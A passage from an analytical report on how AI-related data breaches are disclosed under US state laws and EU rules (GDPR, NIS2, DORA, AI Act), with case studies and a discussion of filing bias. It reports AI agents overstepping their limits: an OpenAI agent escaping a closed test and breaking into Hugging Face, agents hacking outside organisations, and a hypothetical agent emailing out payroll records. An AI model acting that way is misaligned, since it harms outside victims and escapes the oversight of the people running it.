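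Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, though if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the episode may not have led to any of the listed harms. The bigger problem is that the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious, much as American companies make the first judgment under state breach law. Outsiders had to bring the RubyGems episode to light.

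#### Incidents during testing

The AI Act may also leave a gap for incidents that begin in a laboratory. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was in a closed test when it escaped. An AI company could argue that the Act does not cover tests of an unreleased model. Regulators could answer that a test is no longer closed once the agent is inside someone else's servers. They could also cite the Act's explanation of the reporting duty in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, which states that a provider should report if the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this one does not settle the question.

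Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by October 2026 the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and the same doubt about escapes from testing applied to the inquiry.

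In follow-up questions in November, the Commission asked where in the EU the incidents had effects and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Complete reports should have included at least the location of the effects. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

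### The six test cases under European law

The table assumes that every incident happens in the EU and that Article 73 already binds providers of high-risk systems. Its answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and national authorities could disagree with some of them.

| Case | AI failure? | GDPR: personal data breach? | NIS2: significant incident? | DORA: major incident? | AI Act: serious incident? |
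|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerk pastes records into a chatbot | No | Yes | Does not cover insurers | Unlikely | No |
| B: chatbot reveals another customer's order | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too minor to report | Unlikely | Does not cover shops | No |
| C: agent opens payroll records and emails some out | Yes | Yes, for all the records | Only if the damage is considerable | Unlikely, even at a bank | Probably not |
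| D: thief uses a vendor's stolen keys | No | Yes | Possibly | Quite likely, if the clients are banks | No |
| E: criminal attacks a hospital with AI-written code | No | Yes, if the attack reached patient data | Yes, if it disrupted care | Does not cover hospitals | Possibly, for the model's developer |
| F: another organisation's agent breaks in | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, if the victim is a bank | Possibly, for the model's developer |

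The GDPR covers all six cases, provided the attack in case E reached personal data. It is clearer than American law on case A. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has warned that when staff enter personal data into a chatbot, the company behind it may gain unauthorised access to that data. On that view, the insurer cannot easily argue that the chatbot company was just another supplier, at least where staff used the tool without permission.

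Case B shows the same breadth. The shop's chatbot has disclosed personal data to a stranger, which is a breach, and the only remaining issue is whether the customer faces any risk. Disclosing a name, an address and a list of purchases might well be harmless, but not if the customer is hiding from a violent former partner. Because the shop has no way of knowing that, a careful shop would report the breach.

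Under the other laws, whether an incident must be reported depends mainly on how much damage it does. Under DORA, it can also depend on malice. The rules that supplement DORA class an incident as major only if it affects critical services and either involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss or passes at least two other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected, its duration or its cost. A thief using stolen keys clearly meets the condition on malicious access, but an agent that opens payroll files it was not meant to open does not clearly meet it, and payroll may not be a critical service. In case F, a bank might have to decide whether access can be malicious when no person intended it, which is the same difficulty that Washington's definition of a cyberattack creates.

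The AI Act would not require a report of any of the ordinary failures. The shop's chatbot and the agent that sorts support requests are probably not high-risk systems, because the Act reserves that label mainly for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of power networks. The Act could, however, require a report of case E, even though it is not an AI failure. If a criminal used one of the most capable models to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the use of the model would have contributed to one of the listed harms, and Article 55 might oblige its developer to report. But the developer would first have to find out that its model was used, and the hospital might know only that the attackers had good code.

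Case F could produce two reports that nobody outside government would ever connect. The victim would report an intruder to its data protection authority and give the number of people affected. The developer's report to the AI Office would describe an agent and include the cause of the incident.

### What outsiders can see

The GDPR requires an organisation to notify the people affected only when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, and Europe has no equivalent of California's or Washington's collections of notification letters. The AI Act sets up a public database of registered high-risk systems, but it does not list incidents. Outsiders mostly have to rely on annual totals, warnings from regulators, and the decisions authorities publish when they penalise someone.

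Organisations in the Netherlands, a country of about 18 million people, reported more than 44,000 data breaches to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in 2025, up from about 38,000 in 2024. That is more than five times the 8,019 public filings that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse gathered from across the United States for 2025. The gap probably reflects broader reporting rules more than worse data protection. The GDPR covers all personal data and has no minimum number of victims, so a single misaddressed letter can produce a report. These reports should therefore be a good place to look for chatbot errors that affect one person at a time.

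However, the total does not separate AI-related breaches from others. The authority receives too many reports to examine each one closely, so it concentrates on breaches that pose the greatest risk to the people affected. A small AI failure might therefore be filed and get no further attention.

*Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' annual report on breaches, has a chapter on AI titled, in translation, "AI increases risks around phishing and data breaches". Phishing with AI, as in case E, is criminal use of the technology and provides little evidence about whether deployed systems fail.

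The authority's warnings about chatbots are more relevant. It has received several reports of staff sharing the personal data of patients or customers with a chatbot. In one, according to Computable, an employee of a GP practice entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules. This matches case A in almost every detail. The warning mentions the broken rule, which is more detail than most of the American letters give, so a reader can tell that the failure was in staff control and not in the system.

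On 30 December 2025 the authority reported a significant increase in breaches linked to the use of chatbots at work, according to ThreatCluster's *Dutch Watchdog Reports Surge in AI Chatbot Data Breaches*, a news aggregator's summary that gives no figure. More people were using these tools, which could explain the increase. Some of it may also come from organisations that had learned to recognise and report such breaches, since the authority had already told employers that this use could be a breach. Separating the two explanations would require the number of reports and an estimate of how many staff use chatbots.

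### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The best-known European penalty involving an unreported AI-related breach came from Italy. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later found that the same fault had exposed payment-related details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

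OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in a shared connection and go to the next user whose request used that connection. The language model had not generated any of the leaked text, so the incident is not evidence of how language models fail, even if it is classified as "chatbot leaks data". The surrounding website displayed the wrong data, whereas in case B it was in the chatbot's own reply. The incident was therefore an AI failure only if "AI system" includes the whole service.

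The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. The other grounds included training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and weak checks on users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

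A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The annulment alone does not show that the Garante was wrong about the breach, because the court could have rejected the decision on procedural grounds or because of the Garante's other findings. The technical explanation does not depend on the court's ruling, because it came from a public account that OpenAI published within days of the leak and that the GDPR did not require.

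## How organisations describe the part AI played

OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT leak showed outsiders that faulty connection software, not the language model, had sent data to the wrong people. Most organisations explain less, and their choice of words can make AI's part look larger or smaller than it was. For five incidents from 2025 and 2026, the wording can be compared with other sources. Only some of the statements quoted here are breach notifications in the legal sense. Others are blog posts and bulletins that companies wrote for customers, and several of these contain more detail than any state requires.

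### A contractor's upload in New South Wales

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority is an Australian state agency that handles disaster recovery. After the 2022 floods, the state set up a programme in the Northern Rivers region that offered to buy flood-prone homes or help pay to rebuild or raise them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants to the programme to ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses, phone numbers and some health information, according to teiss' *NSW Reconstruction Authority reports data breach linked to former contractor’s use*. The authority estimated early on that up to 3,000 people might be affected.

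The authority named the product and explained what the contractor had done with it. Dissent (2025), in *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT*, quotes the authority's statement in its breach notice that the upload "was not authorised". A reader of the authority's statements alone would conclude that a person had put data into a tool the agency had not approved, which matches the other accounts. The incident is an example of case A, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT did anything unusual with the file.

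A spokesperson said there was no evidence that a "third party" had accessed the data, though the authority could not rule it out. The spokesperson presumably meant anyone other than OpenAI, which is itself a third party and received the whole file. An applicant could easily take the statement to mean that the data had stayed under the government's control. The authority nevertheless treated the upload as a breach, whereas a Californian insurer in the same position could argue that no unauthorised person had acquired the data.

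The public learned of the upload on 6 October, a public holiday, more than six months after it happened. Neither teiss nor Dissent gives the date the authority found out, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. The authority commissioned an independent review of how it had identified and managed the breach.

### Stolen access at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, announced on 19 April 2026 that intruders had broken into its internal systems. They got in through Context.ai, a small AI company whose tool a Vercel employee had used with a work Google account.

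Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to about February, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. The attackers obtained OAuth tokens, which let one application use another on someone's behalf without that person's password. Anyone holding a token can do whatever the person allowed the application to do. The attackers used this access to take over the employee's Google account and, from there, reach some of Vercel's systems. These held environment variables (settings a program reads when it runs, often including passwords and keys) for a reportedly limited number of customers' projects.

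According to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), Vercel's security bulletin explained that the attacker had used the Context.ai integration to take over an employee's account. Vercel's chief executive publicly named Context.ai the same day. The disclosure also helped people who weren't Vercel customers, because anyone who had connected Context.ai to a work account could now check that account.

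According to Trend Micro, the attackers used stolen tokens and needed nothing from a language model, so any product with the same access to the employee's account would have worked equally well. A reader told only that an AI tool had given attackers a way in might wrongly assume that someone had tricked the tool, perhaps by planting instructions in a document it read. The incident closely resembles case D. It would also be an example of shadow AI if the employee had connected the tool without Vercel's approval.

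### One theft from Drift, described six ways

In August 2025 a thief used access tokens from Drift, a chatbot service owned by Salesloft, to steal data from hundreds of its customers. Many of those customers published their own statements, so readers can compare how they described the same event.

Companies used Drift's chatbot to talk to visitors on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's investigation of the theft, reports that between about 8 and 18 August the thief used Drift's OAuth tokens to log in to many companies' Salesforce systems and copy large amounts of data. The thief then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. This is almost exactly case D, because the thief needed the chatbot's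 access but nothing it wrote.

| Source | Words used for Drift |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare (2025), a customer | "chatbot" and "chat agent" |
| SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, from a former customer | "third-party application" |
| Curry (2025), in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, for the security company Zscaler | "marketing software-as-a-service" |
| Larsen and colleagues, for Google | "third-party application" |
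| IT Brew (2025), a news site | "AI-powered sales engagement platform" |
| Neowin's *Cloudflare joins growing list of companies hit by Salesloft AI breach* | "AI chatbot" |

Cloudflare, which provides internet security and other network services, gave by far the most detailed account. The thief logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent part of the next few days learning how the records were organised. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. They found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. Customers may have pasted these tokens into support requests.

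Cloudflare also accepted responsibility for "the choice of tools we use". Its post said that the thief had used a chatbot's access, but gave readers no reason to think that the chatbot had gone wrong. To explain how the thief had obtained the tokens, Cloudflare could only repeat Salesloft's announcement that someone had breached Salesloft's systems.

SpyCloud, a security company, named Drift but described it only as an application, so a reader unfamiliar with the product would think of ordinary business software. Curry's wording for Zscaler gives much the same impression. Both descriptions are accurate, but a search for "AI" or "chatbot" would miss them.

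Neowin's headline misleads in the opposite direction. The article explains that hackers used stolen tokens, but someone who read only the headline could easily record the theft as an AI failure.

"Third-party application" is arguably a better description of Drift than "AI chatbot" for readers studying whether AI systems malfunction, because "AI chatbot" could suggest a malfunction that never happened. That description is less useful to readers studying how much access companies give to AI products. The theft was worthwhile only because a chatbot for website visitors had standing access to customer records, which readers could not tell from the term "marketing software".

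### Mercor's "code scanning tool"

Mercor recruits human experts to help produce training data, which it supplies to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It had confirmed a breach by 2 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services.

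Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June, told affected experts that someone had inserted malware into certain versions of LiteLLM's "widely used code scanning tool". The malware had let the intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March. The letter doesn't mention AI. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) called LiteLLM "a commonly used open-source tool", which is correct but no more informative about what the software does.

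LiteLLM is a library, not a code scanner, and whoever drafted Mercor's letter may have confused it with Trivy, a security scanning tool that LiteLLM's developers used when they built their software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published while the project was still investigating, reported that the developers believed the compromise had begun with Trivy. The attackers then published two infected versions of LiteLLM, which stole credentials from the computers that installed them. METU, a Turkish university, quoted the update's main points in its *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

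An expert who read only the letter would conclude that Mercor had used an infected security product, and would have no reason to connect the breach with AI. Mercor probably wasn't trying to hide anything, since it named LiteLLM and anyone who looked up the name would soon find out what the library was for. It also explained how the malware had got in and when the intruder had access, which makes the letter much more informative than most of those that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse examined. Mercor's public update was vaguer about scale, stating that only "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, without giving a number.

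Whether the letter should have mentioned AI is debatable. LiteLLM passes requests to AI models but isn't a model itself, and malware in any other popular library could have stolen the same credentials. The incident belongs with case D only loosely, because a product used with AI gave thieves their way in. In case D the thief steals keys held by the vendor, but here the malware collected credentials from the customers' own systems. A strict coder could reasonably leave Mercor off a list of incidents involving AI, while a coder interested in the software that companies build around AI models would include it.

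### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because the intruder was an AI system, both companies mentioned AI in their accounts. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the attack, so someone who read only its account could not have told case F from case E.

The attorneys general of 15 states then wrote to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises their demands. They told the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, and to protect from retaliation any employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. In their view, OpenAI may have violated state and federal laws, including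 consumer protection and data privacy laws.

The attorneys general are government lawyers making allegations, so their wording needs as careful a reading as a company's. In the Pennsylvania announcement, they say OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Most readers would take that to mean OpenAI had offered the model to the public, but the agent had escaped from a closed test. The attorneys general later refer to "testing activities". Whether the model was released or escaped during testing affects who was responsible and, under the EU's AI Act, which rules applied.

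OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office was not a breach notification. The Pennsylvania announcement does not mention a breach notification by either company or include one in its list of demands, but that doesn't mean neither company filed one. Hugging Face would have owed residents a notification only if the agent had acquired personal data of a kind listed in state law, and the attorneys general could suspect other violations without knowing whether the agent had acquired such data. In their letter, they ask OpenAI to keep the evidence of what happened. Investigators may eventually learn more about the cause from that evidence than from a breach notification, though the public may never see it.

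### The search for cases B and C

None of these five incidents resembles case B, in which a chatbot reveals one customer's data to another, or case C, in which a company's own agent opens files it was not meant to open. Two web searches for California notices that used the terms "AI tool" and "ChatGPT" found no example of either. This is weak evidence that such notices don't exist, because the searches did not cover every letter in California's list. Companies might also use other words, such as "technical error" for case B or "unauthorised access" for case C. The California Attorney General's collection also leaves out incidents below the 500-resident threshold.

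Two recent entries in California's collection show how little information a search can draw on. Neither gives any sign of AI involvement. One is from Kovack Financial, a Florida company that wrote to customers on 10 August 2026 about an intrusion a year earlier. Its *Notice of Security Incident* (2026) states that an "unknown actor" had gained access to files in its network. The wording suggests an ordinary hacker, which is the most likely explanation, but it would also fit a thief with a vendor's stolen keys, a criminal with AI-written code, or another organisation's agent. It therefore can't distinguish cases D, E and F from each other or from a hack without AI.

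The other entry came from DreamHost, a web hosting company. The California Attorney General's *Submitted Breach Notification Sample* (2026) gives a breach date of 15 August 2026 and links to the company's letter, but does not itself state a cause. The cause was still not public on 27 October. *Unexplained DreamHost Incident Prompts Email, FTP Password Resets* (Arghire, 2026) reported only that the company had taken its File Manager offline for three days and reset some customers' passwords. DreamHost has since said that attackers exploited a vulnerability in File Manager, according to TechRadar's *DreamHost admits major cyberattack saw hackers steal customer data and access inboxes*. This looks like an ordinary software flaw. An AI tool might have helped someone find it, but there is no evidence that one did.

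### Four kinds of wording

The descriptions in these incidents fall into four types, and CB Financial's securities filing supplies a further example of the second.

| Type of wording | Example | Likely mistake by someone who reads nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| AI named as the cause | OpenAI on the attack on Hugging Face | Few, if the organisation also explains what the system did |
| AI mentioned but unnamed | CB Financial's "AI application"; Hugging Face's first account | Guessing which system was involved and whether it failed |
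| AI hidden behind "vendor" or "software" | SpyCloud and Curry on Drift; Mercor on LiteLLM | Missing a link with AI |
| AI blamed where ordinary security failed | Neowin's headline on Drift | Recording a theft as an AI failure |

The New South Wales notice fits the first type only if "cause" includes a tool that someone misused. The authority named ChatGPT as the place where the data went and blamed the contractor for sending it there. Vercel's bulletin similarly named an AI company but attributed the intrusion to stolen access. Both statements are clear because they describe what someone did as well as naming an AI product or company. The contractor "uploaded" a file, and an attacker "took over" an account.

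CB Financial and Hugging Face both left the AI system unnamed, but for different reasons. The bank presumably knew, or could find out, which application had received its customers' data, but the form did not require it to name the application and it may have chosen not to. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent had attacked it. When a disclosure leaves the system unnamed, readers cannot always tell whether the organisation did not know which system was involved or decided not to say.

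In the third type, "hidden" describes the effect on the reader and doesn't imply intent. Drift's customers may have called it an application because that was the plainest word. Mercor's letter described LiteLLM incorrectly but named it, so anyone can correct the description. A letter that referred only to "a third-party vendor" would hide much more, because a researcher would have nothing to look up.

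The fourth type came from a journalist, not from any of the affected organisations, but a company might have reason to use it. Calling an intrusion an AI attack can make it sound new and hard to prevent, while admitting that an old token still worked sounds careless. A company that sells an AI product has the opposite incentive, since it would rather blame a thief or an employee than the product. An AI vendor could therefore play down the part AI played in an incident while its customer emphasises it.

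### Why notices are vague

Some notices are vague because the law allows or requires it. Many state forms have no question about the cause, and Massachusetts forbids companies to explain the nature of a breach in notices to residents. The Massachusetts version of Kovack Financial (2026) states that the company is "unable to provide further detail about the nature of the event" because of state law. It also invites recipients to phone for more information, so customers may still be able to get an explanation.

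Mercor's letter, also on the Massachusetts government's website, does describe the attack. The company either read the rule more loosely or gave the state a copy of its general letter. The state published only summary tables for 2025, but both of these 2026 letters are online, which suggests that researchers should check its site again.

#### Legal privilege

Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep explanations short. After a breach, the people affected often sue, and American courts usually let them demand relevant company documents. Two protections limit what they can get. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A breached company therefore often hires an outside law firm first. The law firm hires technical investigators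 who report to the lawyers, and the company later argues that these protections cover the investigators' findings.

This argument failed in 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's 2019 breach. Mandiant had already been under contract to the bank for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. The court concluded that the bank would have obtained much the same report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely. The ruling gave lawyers a reason to keep investigators' findings away from engineers and managers who could use them for ordinary business purposes.

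*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. It reports that lawyers often tell investigators not to put their findings in a written report, or to leave out recommendations, and restrict who in the company sees the results. The company's own staff may then have no full written account of what went wrong. If nobody writes down why an AI agent opened a payroll folder, the person drafting the breach letter has no written explanation to use, and a regulator who asks for one a year later may find that the people involved no longer remember.

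Privilege protects communications and legal work, not the underlying facts. An employer could tell its staff that an AI agent had emailed their payroll records even if a confidential report contained the same fact. But lawyers may fear that quoting part of a report will forfeit protection for the rest, and that any admission will help the plaintiffs. An employer that writes "unauthorised access" admits much less than one that writes "we gave our agent access to folders it did not need". The pressure to be vague is probably stronger for AI failures like case C than for ordinary hacking, because the explanation usually includes a decision by the company itself. This is an inference, since the interviews were about cyber incidents in general.

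Nothing in the notices quoted here shows that privilege shaped their wording. Ten days after it learned of the Drift theft, Cloudflare published a timeline accurate to the second, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't always stop a company from publishing details. Cloudflare had unusual advantages, though. It employs its own threat investigators, it can gain from being seen to investigate well because it sells security services, and the first break-in was at a supplier.

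#### When the cause is still unknown

An organisation may write a vague notice in good faith because it doesn't yet know the cause when the notice is due. LiteLLM's developers, for example, described their incident as "suspected" while they investigated. Early accounts by skilled investigators can also be wrong. On 26 August 2025, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later they reported that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. A company that wrote to its customers on 27 August might have unknowingly given them false reassurance.

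A company may never learn the cause if the failure happened at a supplier. Drift's customers could study what the thief did in their own systems, but they depended on Salesloft to explain how the tokens had been stolen. Companies that buy AI agents will probably be in the same position. They may have a record of the files an agent opened, while the supplier has the instructions and model outputs that would explain why it opened them.

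A longer investigation does not always produce a better explanation of a breach. Kovack Financial noticed suspicious activity on 28 August 2025 and wrote to customers almost a year later, but it still called the intruder an unknown actor. The only later finding it gave a date for, 16 July 2026, concerned whose information was in the files. Breach laws encourage investigators to spend their time this way, because a company must know whom to write to before it can send a letter, but does not need to know how the intruder got in.

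## How far the filings can serve as evidence of AI failures

Kovack Financial's letter may still help the people who received it, no matter who the intruder was. Researchers, however, want to gather thousands of filings, pick out the ones that concern AI, and use the total to work out how often AI systems fail. To do that, they need to know how many failures never lead to a filing, and whether those failures differ from the ones that do.

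### From a failure to a readable record

An AI failure must meet five conditions before an outsider can recognise it in a breach filing. It must expose data that the law covers, and the laws in California and Washington do not cover the parcel details in case B. Someone must notice it. The incident must meet the threshold for a report, such as California's 500 residents. The organisation must state a cause, and that statement must mention AI, because a phrase like "a software error" does not show whether AI was involved.

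The table follows 1,000 imaginary failures through the filters. All the percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Filter | Share that passes (invented) | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 |
| The failure exposes covered data | 20% | 200 |
| Someone notices | 50% | 100 |
| The incident meets the reporting threshold | 60% | 60 |
| The filing states a cause | 30% | 18 |
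| The stated cause names AI | 50% | 9 |

Suppose that a year later every organisation that states a cause also names AI, perhaps because the state has added a box for it to the form. Readers would then find 18 filings instead of nine. A newspaper could report that AI breaches had doubled, although AI systems had failed just as often as before.

Failures can also rise without readers finding more filings. If failures doubled to 2,000 while the share of filings that state a cause halved to 15%, readers would find nine filings in both years. This is arguably the more realistic worry, because organisations have been explaining causes less often.

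Someone who knew all five shares could work backwards from nine filings to 1,000 failures, but errors in the shares multiply. If each true share could be anywhere from a third smaller to 50% larger than assumed, nine filings would be consistent with anything from about 130 to about 7,600 failures. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if conditions stayed the same and failures were independent, an annual count averaging nine would fall between 4 and 15 in about 19 years out of 20.

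There is a little evidence about the second filter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This suggests that automated monitoring misses many incidents, though it can't show how many were reported by neither people nor monitors. For example, a customer who sees a stranger's address in a chatbot's reply may close the window without reporting it.

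An organisation can also notice a breach without recognising that an AI system caused it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for press-based incident databases, with attribution as a separate step. In case C, the employer might discover that payroll records had left the company but not learn that its own agent had sent them.

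Large, sudden failures are more likely to pass all five filters, so the filings would make failures look larger and more sudden than they usually are among the original 1,000. An agent that emails out 10,000 records at once will probably attract attention and exceed every state's threshold, while a chatbot that shows 10,000 customers one wrong record each may do neither.

### Failures that expose no data

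Many AI failures fall outside breach notification laws because they don't expose personal data to anyone who shouldn't have it. Examples include a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine or encourages a suicidal user, a recruitment system that marks down applicants because of their age, and a driver-assistance system that steers into a barrier. No breach law requires a notice in these cases, so more candid notices would not bring them into the record.

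The filings cover only data breaches, so treating them as a sample of all AI failures would make leaking data look like the main way AI systems fail, whatever the actual mix of failures. Some other failures have their own reporting systems, such as vehicle crashes, whose filings Mengesha and colleagues class as an authoritative source. Wrong advice and biased decisions mostly have no comparable system in the United States.

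### Counting the filings

Even filings that name AI are hard to use for counting AI failures, because one failure at a vendor can produce many filings. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer software led to more than 1,000 notifications and inflated the national totals for 2023 and 2024. A similar flaw in a popular AI assistant could be counted as a thousand separate AI incidents. On 25 November 2026, the live counter on the organization's *Data Breaches* page showed 106,453 notifications for 40,116 breach events, an average of about 2.7 per event.

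Researchers can now correct for some of this. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors* (2026) announced that the database names the vendor where a breach began and links all the affected organisations to it. The downloadable version also includes the full text of the notification letters. Searching those letters for "chatbot" or "AI agent" would test cases B and C much better than web searches. The search would still miss a company that called its chatbot an application, and it can't cover states that publish no letters.

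Filings can also understate a vendor's failure, as they did with the Canvas breach. In December 2024 attackers broke into PowerSchool, which keeps student records for thousands of school districts. Press reports suggested the breach affected as many as 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could confirm fewer than 900,000 people from public filings. PowerSchool had notified on behalf of districts whose data it hosted. Districts that kept the data on their own machines had to file for themselves, and the Clearinghouse found only ten that had done so. Most of the filings listed the number of people affected as unknown.

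Filings also arrive late. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse compared the breach and notification dates for 13,729 breach events from 2020 to 2025 and found that the gap was most often 91 to 180 days. It was six months to a year for nearly a quarter of the events and more than a year for 7%. By the time a notice about an AI agent appears, the company may well have replaced the model the agent was using.

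A change in the reporting delay can look like a change in the number of breaches. If the typical delay fell from five months to one, as California's new deadline might encourage, notices filed during the year of the change would cover about 16 months of breaches. The annual count would rise by a third that year and fall back the next. Pressure to file faster is also growing in other states. Godfrey (2026), in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, writes that attorneys general increasingly treat a late notice as a violation in its own right.

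#### No count of systems in use

Even a perfect count of failures would not give a failure rate, because no breach law requires organisations to report how many AI systems they run or how often people use them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that any raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm.

They show how much this matters by estimating how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to about 4 million in 2025, which on its own would suggest that the chatbots had become more dangerous to use. But the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third.

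The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 32% probability that the data could not settle the question. Even a rough figure for the use of AI agents with access to personal data would be an improvement, because without one a researcher can't tell whether ten notices about agents came from among a hundred companies using them or a hundred thousand.

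### The fake notices in Maine

In June 2026 Maine's portal published notices of two breaches that had not happened. One, dated 8 June, named the messaging platform Discord and claimed that "insider wrongdoing" had affected more than 10 million people. SC Media's *Discord data breach claim filed with Maine AG raises red flags* lists several oddities in the notice, including its claim that Discord took more than a year to discover a July 2024 breach. Discord had disclosed a real breach in 2025, but it involved the identity documents of roughly 70,000 people, according to SecurityWeek's *Maine Disables Data Breach Portal Due to Fake Submissions*.

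The other notice appeared on 11 June and claimed that a breach had affected 2.4 million users of VRChat, a virtual-reality social platform. Whoever wrote it had made up the letterhead and the employee who supposedly submitted it. VRChat complained that the notice stayed online for several hours despite the company's efforts to have it removed.

The Maine Attorney General's office confirmed in a statement, *Abuse of Data Breach Reporting System*, that both notices were hoaxes by "an unknown entity unrelated to either company". Smalley reported in *Maine closes data breach portal to the public after fake reports* that the portal had always let people post notices without review. There may have been other fakes that nobody has identified.

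An older entry supports that suspicion. In 2022 a self-described security researcher used the form to report a supposed breach of Maine's own website, and entered a phrase in the field for the number of residents affected. The Office of the Maine Attorney General published the entry among its breach notices anyway. The warning may have been sincere, but it did not come from an organisation reporting its own breach.

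Two hoaxes among nearly 6,000 entries hardly affect the portal's totals, but one hoax among nine AI filings would be 11% of the evidence. Hoaxers also seem to prefer famous names, and AI companies have some of the most famous ones. The main reason to trust a filing is that the company is responsible for it, which isn't true of a notice that a stranger submitted in its name. A researcher should therefore confirm any surprising notice with the organisation before relying on it.

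### Filings compared with AI incident databases

The main alternatives to breach filings are databases built largely from news reports. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The table compares breach filings with the first two databases, and its figures for those databases come from Mengesha and colleagues (2026).

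| | US breach filings | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40,116 breach events, with or without AI | 1,460 AI incidents | 9,218 AI incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Source of the account | The organisation that reports the breach | Mostly news articles that volunteers submit | News articles from a commercial service |
| Checking before publication | Varies; none in Maine until June 2026 | Human editors | Language models sort the articles |
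| Common counting problem | Several filings for one breach | Some entries cover a group of events | Later articles can become new incidents |

The press-based databases cover many more kinds of failure, including crashes, wrongful arrests and harmful advice, all of which breach filings leave out. But they depend on a small number of people and publications. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. The Guardian was the most frequent source, and the others near the top were also American or British outlets. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of incidents were American.

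Journalists favour dramatic stories in which AI's role is obvious. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The scoring model may harm more people, but nobody has the money to sue and no reporter writes about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event to report.

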